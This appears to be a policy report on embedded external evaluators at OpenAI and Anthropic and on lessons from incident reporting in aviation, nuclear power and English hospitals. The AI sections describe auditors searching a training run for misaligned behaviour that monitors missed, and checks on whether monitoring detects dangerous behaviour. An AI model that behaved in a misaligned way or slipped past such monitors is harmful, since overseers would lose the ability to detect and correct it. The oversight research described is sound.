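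The rule about conversations is stricter. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told an assessor that one of OpenAI's monitors was switched off for a week in the spring, for example, Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm this or look for the gap in the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. But if that week fell outside the agreed period, Apollo might never see the logs, and the public wouldn't learn what the engineer had said.

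Such a rule has some merit, because employees misremember things and a casual remark is poor evidence. An assessor should want to confirm employees' statements even without the rule. But the company under assessment decides whether to confirm them, and the company has the most to lose by doing so. Apollo's right to report a refusal is therefore valuable, and perhaps the best protection in the agreement.

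### METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI

METR plans two assessments. In the first, it will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour). It will try to find failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only for this run and within the agreed access and resources. It will be able to sample model versions from different stages, records of the model's behaviour in training and tests, and monitoring records.

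Mother Jones points out a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that this arrangement is "less expansive" than what METR proposed in October. METR had proposed that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. In the second assessment, METR would check whether OpenAI's systems can detect dangerous behaviour, but Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that the scope was still under discussion.

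Transluce will examine whether the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training are good enough. In 2027 it also plans to study how OpenAI uses the results to decide whether a model is ready for release. That second stage may be more useful, because even an excellent test achieves little if managers can ignore the results. Transluce has access only to models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

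Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Its researchers will use Goodfire's software to monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. Goodfire says it will have "deep access" to OpenAI's internal models and systems but explains little about what that means. OpenAI's description of the work gives no end date. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of them during the work.

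Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He seems right, since someone who helps a lab improve its model can hardly give an independent opinion of the result. He is glad that OpenAI is getting the help. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

### The critics, the dismissals and OpenAI's answer

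Many AI safety researchers said that these agreements fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story on Boise State Public Radio). None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack, the chat system staff use to discuss their work. Von Arx thinks conversations with employees matter because they help assessors find their blind spots. If assessors don't know that an experiment took place, for example, they won't know to ask for its results.

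Mother Jones objects that OpenAI approves individual members of some assessors' teams and has given each organisation different terms. Different terms make some sense when the assessors are studying different things, but the signatories of the Forum's letter want the conditions for embedded evaluators to become increasingly standard.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to talk to employees who aren't on the approved list, and they have a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they are important to the safety claims being assessed.

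The reply about standards is only partly convincing. The Forum had published its conditions two months earlier, and METR and SecureBio had already started using the Forum's more detailed standard. Anthropic had agreed to much broader terms with METR in October, so OpenAI had at least one example to copy.

The criticism was sharper because in October OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, who later said they worried that the company was retreating from its promise to embed evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. When OpenAI announced the four agreements, Korbak wrote that Altman's promise now looked like "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. In his view, embedded auditing works only if the auditors have employee-level access, rather than being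 hired for a specific job.

OpenAI describes these agreements as a first phase that it intends to build on. The NPR story doesn't include OpenAI's reasons for the dismissals, and the timing alone doesn't show that they were connected to the three employees' complaint about the promise to embed evaluators.

Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the agreements, because nobody forced OpenAI to sign them and the assessors are credible, but he also thinks they don't meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI's announcement cited the White House accord and left out the pledge. Mowshowitz reads this as a sign that the company is backing away from the pledge, though he hopes he is wrong.

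### How the terms compare with the Forum's conditions

METR's arrangement at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI are the two with the most detailed published terms.

| Condition in the Forum's letter | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Independence and editorial control | Takes no money from Anthropic; Anthropic has no veto | Publishes its own conclusions; excludes staff with a financial interest in OpenAI |
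| Several evaluators with different expertise | METR has by far the most access; SecureBio and Faculty have less | One of four organisations, each with its own question |
| Redactions only for specific reasons | Narrow categories set in advance; METR may publicly dispute a redaction | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo may explain the effect on its conclusions |
| Protection from retaliation | Donations fund METR, but Anthropic chooses its evaluators | OpenAI chooses its assessors |
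| Access like a senior employee's | Similar to Anthropic's risk teams, except for customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Agreed claims, models and periods; no internal chat |
| Candid conversations with staff | Employees may talk to METR as they would to a colleague | OpenAI approves the contacts and must attest to what they say, unless Apollo can prove it |

Anthropic's terms come much closer to the letter but still fall short, because they let Anthropic withhold its model architecture. The Forum's exception covers only data that belongs to customers and other third parties. OpenAI does better on variety, since four organisations are asking different questions and none depends on another's conclusions.

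Neither lab can offer much reassurance that it won't retaliate against an assessor while it can still choose a different one next time, as plants could under Gujarat's old audit system.

### METR's first findings at Anthropic

METR began an investigation at Anthropic before the pledges, to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. It worked there from August 12 to October 29 and published its report on November 5. Anthropic gave it data about training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff.

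METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but this estimate is very uncertain. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR gave little weight to informal Slack polls in which employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. The employees had put little effort into their answers, and faster individuals don't necessarily make the whole company equally fast.

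Access to unreleased models noticeably raised METR's estimate. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times with one of its models, Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate, using the same kind of benchmark scores, was 1.9 times because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic had finished training three such models since July. An evaluator limited to released models would have had no results from them.

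Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says it removed most of the evidence it considered most useful for its conclusions. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. This is a particular problem for its conclusion that it saw no significant obstacle to further rapid progress over the next 12 months. METR isn't confident in this, and its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation.

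Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what was driving the acceleration would be commercially damaging and might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He also said the investigation was separate from the embedded evaluators Amodei had promised.

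McCandlish's argument is fairly strong against publishing the evidence, and it shows how an audit's results can be dangerous to share even when its procedures aren't. It is weaker against showing the evidence to a second evaluator under the same confidentiality rules. Someone with no connection to METR could read the unredacted report and say publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusions, without giving competitors a roadmap.

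## Confidential incident reporting in aviation

Outside assessors rely partly on what employees tell them, and employees may say little about their own mistakes if they expect punishment. The United States has addressed this problem in aviation since 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which takes confidential reports of incidents and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others. NASA runs the system, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, provides most of the money.

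### The near miss before TWA flight 514

On December 1, 1974, TWA flight 514 diverted to Dulles airport, near Washington, because of crosswinds at its original destination. A controller cleared it for the approach while it was still 44 nautical miles (81 km) away. The pilots thought they could now descend to 1,800 feet, but that altitude was safe only on a later part of the approach. The plane hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

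The official investigators blamed the crew's decision to descend but traced it to unclear air traffic control procedures, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *‘Inadequacies and … a Misunderstanding’*. The pilots and the controller had each misunderstood what the other was responsible for. The FAA had known for several years that the terminology caused confusion.

Six weeks before the crash, a United Airlines crew misunderstood the same instruction on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. The crew realised this after landing and told United, which warned its own pilots. Aviation Safety magazine recounts that the warning did not reach other airlines because the industry had no good way to share it.

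Linda Connell, who directed ASRS until 2018, adds a detail that complicates the usual account in *Secret is safe*, an article from AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. She says that United had also told the FAA, which "didn't know what to do with the information". If so, a channel for sending reports wouldn't have been enough. Someone would also have had to recognise the important reports and warn the other airlines.

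### Why the reports go to NASA

The FAA set up a reporting programme in the spring of 1975, but received no reports in the first six months. Pilots had reason to hold back, since the FAA could take away their licences. The main pilots' union said the regulator couldn't be the one to receive reports. It suggested NASA, which understood flying, already had researchers studying human error in aviation, and had no power to punish pilots for mistakes.

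ASRS opened on April 15, 1976, and received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to a NASA memorandum by Billings. The choice of who received the reports may not fully explain the sharp contrast with the FAA's own programme, because the FAA's deputy administrator, James Dow, had also insisted on strong legal protection for reporters.

NASA tries to stay independent of everyone with an interest in the reports. Its analysts include active and retired pilots, but NASA doesn't let them hold ongoing jobs with the FAA or an airline. NASA also pays the director of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), so that the director's salary doesn't come from the regulator.

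### How NASA handles a report

One pilot reported that a patch of concrete beside a runway at Los Angeles airport looked like a taxiway but led nowhere. A crew that mistook it for one might steer off the runway.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read such a report within five working days and decide how urgent it is. They combine it with any other reports of the same event, and if it might justify an alert, they search the database for similar incidents. An analyst may also phone the reporter. In a case like this one, the analyst might ask whether it was raining or whether the airport chart showed the concrete.

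The reporter's name and contact details are on a strip at the top of the form. After the analysis, NASA time-stamps the strip and returns it to the reporter without keeping a copy, so it can't call the reporter again or give the name to anyone else. The analysts also remove other identifying details, and in the public database they often replace the airport's name with the placeholder "Airport ZZZ". NASA then destroys the originals.

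An alert has to identify the airport, rather than call it "ZZZ", so that someone can fix the hazard. In January 2023, NASA sent the manager of Los Angeles airport a For Your Information notice. NASA uses these notices for less urgent hazards and Alert Bulletins for time-critical ones. Koteskey's *ASRS Reporting* reproduces the reply, in which the airport explained that the concrete was part of a tunnel and had to stay. The airport had already painted it green with a yellow X, which met the official standards, but accepted that the markings might be hard to see in bad weather. It promised to enlarge the X and move it closer to the runway.

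Few reports lead to an alert. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) gives totals of more than 2.3 million reports and 8,150 alerts by April 2026. NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, though in February 2026 it received 8,846, over half of them from airline and air taxi pilots. It issued 36 alerts that month, about one for every 250 reports.

### What protection reporters get

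Reporters get two kinds of protection. The first covers the report. A federal regulation bars the FAA from using an ASRS report, or information derived from one, to punish anyone, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. The FAA has also promised not to ask NASA for reports.

The second covers the reporter when the FAA learns about a violation in some other way. The FAA can still find that the person broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend their licence if they meet the conditions in its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The FAA waives the penalty because it sees filing a report as evidence of a "constructive attitude", which tends to prevent future violations. It doesn't explain each condition, but most of the reasons are easy to guess.

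| Condition for the waiver | Likely reason |
|---|---|
| The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate | A pilot could otherwise plan to break a rule and file a report as insurance |
| It did not involve a criminal offence | A safety programme shouldn't shelter smugglers or hijackers |
| It did not involve an accident | Accident investigators need to know who was involved, and the chance to prevent harm has passed |
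| It did not lead to FAA action that disclosed a lack of qualification or competency | A pilot who can't fly safely is still dangerous after confessing |
| The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the five years before the event | People who keep breaking rules can't rely on the waiver |
| The person proves that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it | Memories are fresh, and the person can't wait to see whether the FAA investigates |

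Suppose a pilot strays into restricted airspace by mistake and a controller notices on radar. The FAA can investigate using the radar records. If the pilot meets the other conditions and produces the time-stamped strip as proof of having filed a report, the FAA can record the violation but won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence. NASA doesn't have to confirm who sent the report, and it couldn't, because it has kept no record of that.

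A pilot can use the waiver only once in five years but can send any number of reports (NASA, 2023). The waiver also doesn't mention revoking a licence, so it isn't the blanket immunity some pilots imagine.

ASRS does not keep reports of accidents or crimes confidential. NASA forwards accident reports to the FAA and the accident investigators, and reports of crimes to the FAA and the Justice Department, with the reporter's name attached. It asks people not to send such reports to ASRS. This exclusion is harsh on anyone who misunderstands the rules, but it probably makes the waiver easier to defend politically.

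It's hard to know how much the waiver matters to reporters. AOPA calls it a myth that most people report for the immunity, and says that about 42% of reports have nothing to do with breaking rules. The other 58% might, so the figure is weak evidence for AOPA's claim. According to the FAA, nobody has breached reporters' confidentiality while NASA has run the system.

### What the reports can and can't show

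People choose whether to report, so the number of reports doesn't measure how dangerous flying is. NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days and now receives more than 10,000, but flying hasn't become 25 times as dangerous. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, which NASA (2021) attributed to the pandemic, when far fewer planes were flying.

New ways of reporting also change the number of reports. In November 2009, ASRS began processing copies of reports from a new programme for air traffic controllers. Rosenkrans (2012) found in *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)* that controllers were sending far more reports than before, although their work had not become worse.

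A fall in reports is just as ambiguous. The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs a reporting programme for charter companies and other operators, received fewer reports in 2025. It suggested that safety might have improved or that the drop might be seasonal, but warned that people might have stopped taking part, according to the aviation news service AIN (2025). The foundation's *ACSF ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2026) concludes that its data can show where risk is concentrated but can't yet measure how much the risk has changed.

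Analysts choose which reports enter the public ASRS database, which adds a second layer of selection. The Flight Safety Foundation describes this choice as subjective, and AOPA put the share of reports included at about 7%. NASA also doesn't check whether the reports are true. If the database has fifty reports about one airport and five about another, the first may be more dangerous, but it may also be busier, have more pilots who are inclined to file reports, or have a problem that interested the analysts.

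The reports are much better at showing how something can go wrong than how often it does. A single accurate account of a misunderstood clearance is enough to prove that the wording can mislead a competent crew. Charles Billings, who helped design ASRS, thought its value came from studying the reporters' stories carefully, not from counting them. This is a reasonable view, but it means the FAA can't use ASRS to determine whether a hazard is common enough to justify an expensive remedy.

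### Whether the alerts change anything

From 2006 to 2015, NASA issued 2,212 alerts and received 939 responses (Connell, 2016, *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*).

| What the recipient said | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Acted because of the alert | 21% |
| Had started to act before the alert arrived | 15% |
| Had started to act because of the alert but not finished | 11% |
| Disputed the facts | 22% |
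| Found too little information to act on | 12% |
| Agreed with the facts but saw no problem | 7% |
| Other responses, such as still investigating | 12% |

So recipients reported completing action because of an alert about 200 times, or less than once for every ten alerts. They disputed the facts slightly more often. Some of the majority who did not reply may have fixed the problem anyway, and some of those who reported action may have done very little. In the system's first quarter, recipients said they were taking action in 70 of 108 responses, a noticeably higher share, perhaps because the early reports exposed some obvious problems that nobody had fixed yet.

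Individual cases are more persuasive. In its reply, the Los Angeles airport directly linked its new markings to the notice. In another case from 2023, the FAA found that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern and arranged to correct them. Pilots also complained to ASRS that mirrors at a solar power plant in the California desert were dazzling them. NASA issued an alert, the mirrors were eventually repositioned, and complaints fell.

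NASA also claims some credit for much larger changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars pilots from non-essential activities during critical parts of a flight. The evidence for these claims is weaker, because major rules have many causes. For example, AOPA credits ASRS with helping to show that controllers should state an altitude when they clear a plane for an approach, but the Flight Safety Foundation describes a very similar change as part of the FAA's response to the TWA crash. Both accounts may be right, but it's hard to tell how much ASRS contributed.

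None of this shows how many accidents ASRS has prevented, and NASA accepts that nobody can know. The system's neutrality makes the question harder to answer. Connell explains in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* that ASRS doesn't monitor or demand corrective action because people might stop reporting if it seemed to take sides. As a result, a recipient can ignore an alert and NASA will do nothing about it.

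### Airline programmes and pooled flight data

Many airlines also run an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), in which employees report safety problems to a committee that normally includes the company, the FAA and the employees' union. An airline that learns about a confusing checklist this way can rewrite it without waiting for an alert from NASA. By 2016, 110 airlines and other operators were sending copies of their ASAP reports to ASRS, which is another reason ASRS now receives more reports.

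The disadvantage is that the employer is involved. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, companies can generally still investigate and discipline employees over what happened, unless the employee's own report is the only source of the information. So a pilot may prefer to tell NASA about a mistake that would be embarrassing at work.

Neither kind of programme receives reports of mistakes that nobody noticed or wanted to admit. Flight data can fill some of this gap. Many airliners record their speed, altitude and other measurements throughout each flight, and airlines use software to look for anything unusual, such as a plane that came in to land too fast. The FAA's Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) pools flight data from many airlines and combines them with voluntary reports and other sources. Analysts know how many flights the data cover, so they can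 calculate how often something happens, which they can't do with ASRS reports.

Voluntary reports complement flight data because pilots can explain what they were thinking. A recorder on the United plane in 1974 could have shown that it was too low, but only the crew could explain that they had taken the clearance as permission to descend. Flight data are also missing for many small private planes, whose pilots can still write to NASA.

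### What the design depends on

Others have copied the basic design with little trouble. Britain started a similar system in 1982 and Canada in 1985, and NASA now runs one for American railways. The forms and rules are public, and publishing them doesn't seem to have done any harm. This supports the 2024 report's view that incident reporting is safe to share, as far as the procedure goes. But ASRS also relies on conditions that can't be reproduced by copying its forms and rules.

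Confidential incident reporting in aviation benefits from having many similar operators. Thousands of crews use the same runways, aircraft and radio phrases, so a warning from one crew is useful to many others. Having so many crews also helps hide who sent a report, an advantage that AI labs lack.

Reporters also have to trust the recipient. NASA had technical expertise but no enforcement powers, and it involved the industry from the start through an advisory committee. Reporters only have to trust NASA with their names until it returns the identification strip and destroys the original report, because after that it has no record of who they are. An organisation collecting reports from AI labs could do the same, but it would then be unable to ask reporters follow-up questions months later.

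The last condition is a regulator that can waive a penalty feared by the people who report incidents. Pilots need a licence to work, and the FAA can suspend it, so a promise not to suspend it is valuable to them. AI researchers don't need a licence, so an engineer who reports a mistake is more likely to worry about being fired or sued by the lab. If a regulator waived the lab's fine, that would not protect the engineer from either.

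## Incident reporting in nuclear plants and hospitals

Pilots report incidents to NASA voluntarily, but the companies that run American nuclear plants have to report certain events to their regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In England, hospitals and other health services send more than two million reports a year to a national database. In both industries, collecting reports has been easier than getting the lessons to the people who need them.

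### What nuclear plants must report

A plant usually has to report a serious event to the NRC first by telephone and then in writing. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* gives plants between one and eight hours to make the call. The written report, called a licensee event report, is due within 60 days of the event's discovery.

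| Deadline | Examples of what triggers it |
|---|---|
| 1 hour, by telephone | The plant declares an emergency, or its operators deliberately depart from the operating limits in its licence to protect the public |
| 4 hours, by telephone | The protection system shuts down a running reactor unexpectedly, or the plant plans a news release about a safety matter |
| 8 hours, by telephone | A main safety barrier is seriously degraded, or a contaminated person needs treatment at an outside hospital |
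| 60 days, in writing | The plant broke its operating limits, or a single cause disabled equipment in several safety systems |

During an event, the plant's staff must tell the NRC about any deterioration and any plant behaviour they don't understand. If the NRC asks, someone has to stay on the line.

Nuclear plants must also report near misses, but they don't have to report the failure of one pump as a near miss if an identical pump in the same system was ready to take over.

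*Licensee event report system*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a nuclear plant's written report to describe the event clearly enough for a reader who knows nuclear plants, but not this particular one, to follow. The plant must explain how it discovered each failure, what caused it if the cause is known, what part human error played and what the plant will do to prevent a repeat. It must also list any similar past events, give the manufacturer and model number of each failed component so other plants can check whether they have the same part, and name an employee who can answer questions.

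The NRC releases these reports to the public, according to its *Event Report Guidelines 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73*, but publishing a report doesn't mean the agency agrees with it. One of the NRC's public tables, *50.73 Licensee Event Reports that may report Defects and Noncompliance*, warns that the information comes from the plant, that the agency has not confirmed a defect, and that other plants don't have to act on the information.

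Nuclear plants therefore publish reports much like the completed incident reports that seemed risky for AI labs to share. Publishing them carries less risk for nuclear plants, however, because details such as the model number of a broken valve won't help a competitor build a better reactor, and plants report security incidents under separate rules.

In 2000 the NRC changed its rules to reduce or eliminate reports of events with little or no safety significance (*reporting requirements for nuclear power reactors and independent spent fuel storage installations*, 2000). In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, asked the NRC to go further and stop requiring immediate notification of anything short of an emergency. The NRC agreed to consider the issue in *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency Events* (2021), but the notification requirements were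 still in force in July 2026.

### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On September 24, 1977, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost the flow of water to its steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Derivan (2014), the shift supervisor that day, describes the event in *TMI operators did what they were trained to do*. The cooling water around the reactor heated up and expanded until the pressure forced open a relief valve. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and the reactor began to lose its cooling water.

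An instrument showed the operators the water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor that keeps the cooling water under pressure. The level was rising, which misled them into thinking the reactor had too much water, when water was escaping through the valve at the top of the tank. So they interfered with the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. After about 20 minutes they closed a second valve, which stopped the leak. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, and the mistake had no serious consequences.

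Eighteen months later, on March 28, 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators again trusted the rising water level and reduced the flow from the emergency pumps from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. This time the leak lasted more than two hours. Much of the reactor core was out of the water for long periods and was severely damaged. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* concluded that even with the valve stuck open, the core would have escaped damage if the operators had not reduced the flow from the pumps.

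Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, and the NRC had investigated the Davis-Besse event. One of the manufacturer's engineers had warned in an internal memo that damage to the fuel was "quite possible, perhaps probable" if the same thing happened at full power. An NRC official had pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, had analysed the misleading water level and sent his work to the manufacturer and the NRC. According to the Kemeny Commission, neither the manufacturer nor the NRC told the utilities what operators should do.

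As with the near miss before the TWA crash, the people who could have sent a warning already had the information, so a stricter duty to report would have made little difference. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #9*, sharing the information might have prevented the meltdown. "Might" seems right, because the Three Mile Island operators also had poor emergency procedures and more than 100 alarms going off. But a short warning not to trust the water level would have addressed the mistake that did the most damage.

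### How the industry shares its experience

In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), partly so that plants would learn from each other. INPO's *Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network (SEE-IN) Program Description* (1982) explains how the early system worked.

Most of its information came from the compulsory reports. Utilities mailed them to INPO and the NRC at the same time, so INPO didn't have to wait for the government to process them. Each utility also named someone INPO could telephone with questions. INPO asked plants to post important events promptly on a computer network called Nuclear Notepad. If INPO heard about an event that wasn't there, it asked the utility to post a notice. If the utility refused, INPO asked for permission to post one itself.

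An experienced reviewer then sorted each report as significant, not significant or in need of more study. INPO dropped a report only if a second reviewer independently agreed that it wasn't significant. INPO estimated that 3–4% of events would go on to detailed analysis. For significant events, it sent all the utilities a quick notice and often a longer report with recommendations. Each utility decided how to apply the recommendations.

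Under this system, a reviewer reading about Davis-Besse could have phoned the plant to ask why the operators had interfered with the pumps. INPO could then have told every plant with a similar reactor to correct its instructions. The NRC endorsed the network because it would save each plant from hiring a large staff to screen raw data from the whole industry.

Besides accounts of failures, INPO now collects data on components, power output and the number of events, which members can view on a digital platform, according to an INPO executive in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear (Information) Power* reports that INPO also collects solutions that worked at one plant and passes them to others.

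### Why utilities tell INPO what they don't publish

INPO's reports on individual plants have drawn on candid comments from employees. An engineer who thinks a supervisor cuts corners may say so to a visiting expert, but probably not if the remark could appear in a newspaper.

INPO began giving these reports to the NRC in 1982. Two years later, the NRC refused to release them to a campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, which sued, according to Edwards in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n*. In 1992 a federal appeals court sided with the NRC, ruling that the government can withhold commercial information that a company has provided voluntarily and wouldn't normally make public, according to ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992). The Justice Department described this as a new standard, separate from the existing test for other business information.

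INPO's reports on operating experience are all confidential, so outsiders can't easily check whether INPO missed a warning or whether a plant ignored one. When the Union of Concerned Scientists wrote about INPO's work, it couldn't cite any particular report.

Utilities also have selfish reasons to help each other. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, explains that INPO rests on the belief that one accident could ruin every nuclear company. The 2011 Fukushima accident, for example, prompted Germany to close its nuclear plants. Sharing may also save money in the shorter term, since INPO executive Jeff Place says even a very simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. In 1998, MIT researchers modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns.

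AI labs have some of the same reasons to cooperate as utilities. But many utilities have little to lose by helping each other because they sell electricity in different regions, while AI labs compete for the same customers worldwide.

Membership of INPO is voluntary, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs. Of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors, however, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Another, Oklo, hoped to join, and an adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit. Camacho reports that the NRC's chairman has defended a plan for fewer inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. That culture developed among the established utilities, so it is a weak argument for inspecting startups less.

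INPO's independence is also limited. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes a board of 12 chief executives and two presidents, all from member utilities. Having such a board probably helps INPO get its members' attention, but it would be a poor arrangement if only the industry received reports.

Compulsory reporting provides that outside check. A utility that tells INPO about an event still has to tell the NRC, and INPO has relied on those reports to the NRC from the beginning. The two kinds of reporting have coexisted for decades, which gives little support to the idea that a duty to report will stop companies from talking to each other.

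### Incident reporting in English hospitals

England's National Health Service (NHS) began collecting incident reports nationwide in 2003, through the National Reporting and Learning System. A nurse who gave a patient the wrong dose would normally file a report in the hospital's own system. The hospital could investigate, and it sent a copy of the report, with the names removed, to the national database. Patients could also report directly.

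Most of this reporting was voluntary, but from 2010 hospitals had to notify the healthcare regulator of deaths and severe harm, which they could do through the same system. By the end of the 2010s, the database received more than two million reports a year, and about seven in ten described incidents that caused no harm.

Clinicians on the national safety team read each report of death or severe harm. They searched the rest for patterns when they suspected a wider problem. If they found a danger that other hospitals might not know about, they could issue an alert.

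Hospitals put gel granules in urine bottles to prevent spills, but some confused patients put the granules in their mouths, where they swelled and could cause choking. The NHS issued an alert in 2017. More patients came to harm, and in 2019 the NHS issued a second alert, telling hospitals that still used the granules to restrict them strictly. Incident reporting had identified a danger that few hospitals would have seen more than once, but the first alert wasn't enough to remove it.

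National alerts now list specific actions and a deadline, and the regulator can act against hospitals that don't comply. That makes them much stronger than NASA's aviation alerts, which recipients can ignore.

A newer system, Learn from Patient Safety Events, started in 2021 and had fully replaced the old one by mid-2024. It makes reporting easier for staff outside hospitals, such as those in family doctors' practices, who rarely used the old system. Staff can also record examples of good care.

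### How much harm the reports miss

Even two million reports may cover only a small part of what goes wrong. Researchers can find out how much hospital staff report by reading patients' medical records for signs of harm and checking whether anyone filed a report.

In 2007, the medical journal BMJ published *Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents in an NHS hospital*, by Sari, Sheldon and colleagues. They reviewed the medical records of 1,006 admissions to a large English hospital in early 2004 and compared them with the hospital's incident reports. The two sources together revealed 324 incidents, of which 270 appeared only in the medical records, 21 only in the incident reports, and 33 in both.

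The gap was wider for incidents that hurt someone. The records showed patient harm in 110 admissions, and the reporting system had picked up only six of them, about 5%. The data come from one hospital more than twenty years ago, so the exact figure may not apply elsewhere. Medical records are also incomplete, as the 21 extra incidents show, and they may not mention a near miss that never affected the patient.

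In 2012, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services published *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, which found a similar problem on a larger scale. For an earlier review, physicians had examined the records of 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008, all covered by Medicare, the government insurance programme mainly for older people. The inspector general then asked the hospitals whether their staff had reported the harm the physicians found.

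Hospital reporting systems had captured an estimated 14% of the events. Staff hadn't thought 62% of the events needed reporting, and another 25% were of a kind they usually reported but hadn't this time. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.) The physicians had judged about half of the harm to be unpreventable, so some staff may have seen a known side effect of a treatment rather than an incident. Fear of punishment therefore can't fully explain the missing reports, and staff also need to know which events to report.

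Nuclear plants can report incidents more easily than hospitals because the incidents are easier to notice. When a reactor shuts itself down, everyone in the control room knows and the instruments record it, whereas an infection caught in hospital may look like part of the patient's original illness. A legal duty to report works best when the event is hard to overlook, and many failures of AI models may be as easy to miss as these infections.

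### When more reports mean less harm

Because hospital staff report so few harmful events, a change in the number of reports can mislead, as it can in aviation. Suppose a hospital starts with 1,000 harmful events a year and its staff report 5% of them, as in the English study. The next year, it prevents some of the harm, and training staff to recognise incidents raises the share they report to 14%, the American figure. In the third year, a new manager starts blaming people for mistakes, and the number of reports halves.

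| Year | Harmful events | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| 2 | 800 | 14% | 112 |
| 3 | 800 | 7% | 56 |

Harm fell by a fifth in the second year and stayed the same in the third, while the hospital became worse at noticing it. Someone who saw only the last column would wrongly conclude that the hospital became twice as dangerous in the second year and recovered in the third. Reading a random sample of medical records every year would distinguish changes in harm from changes in how much of it the hospital notices.

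Hutchinson, Young and colleagues compared English hospitals in *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data in acute hospitals* (2009). Staff at hospitals with more incident reports tended to rate the safety culture more highly, and there was no apparent link between the number of reports and death rates. This doesn't prove that a hospital with many reports is safe, but it would be a mistake to punish a hospital for reporting more. The same would apply to an AI lab that disclosed more incidents than its competitors.

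### Too many reports to act on

Macrae, who studies safety in healthcare and aviation, argues in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016) that hospitals copied aviation's enthusiasm for collecting reports but not enough of its effort to investigate them. The American study gives this some support, since hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 events that staff had reported and changed their policies after only five.

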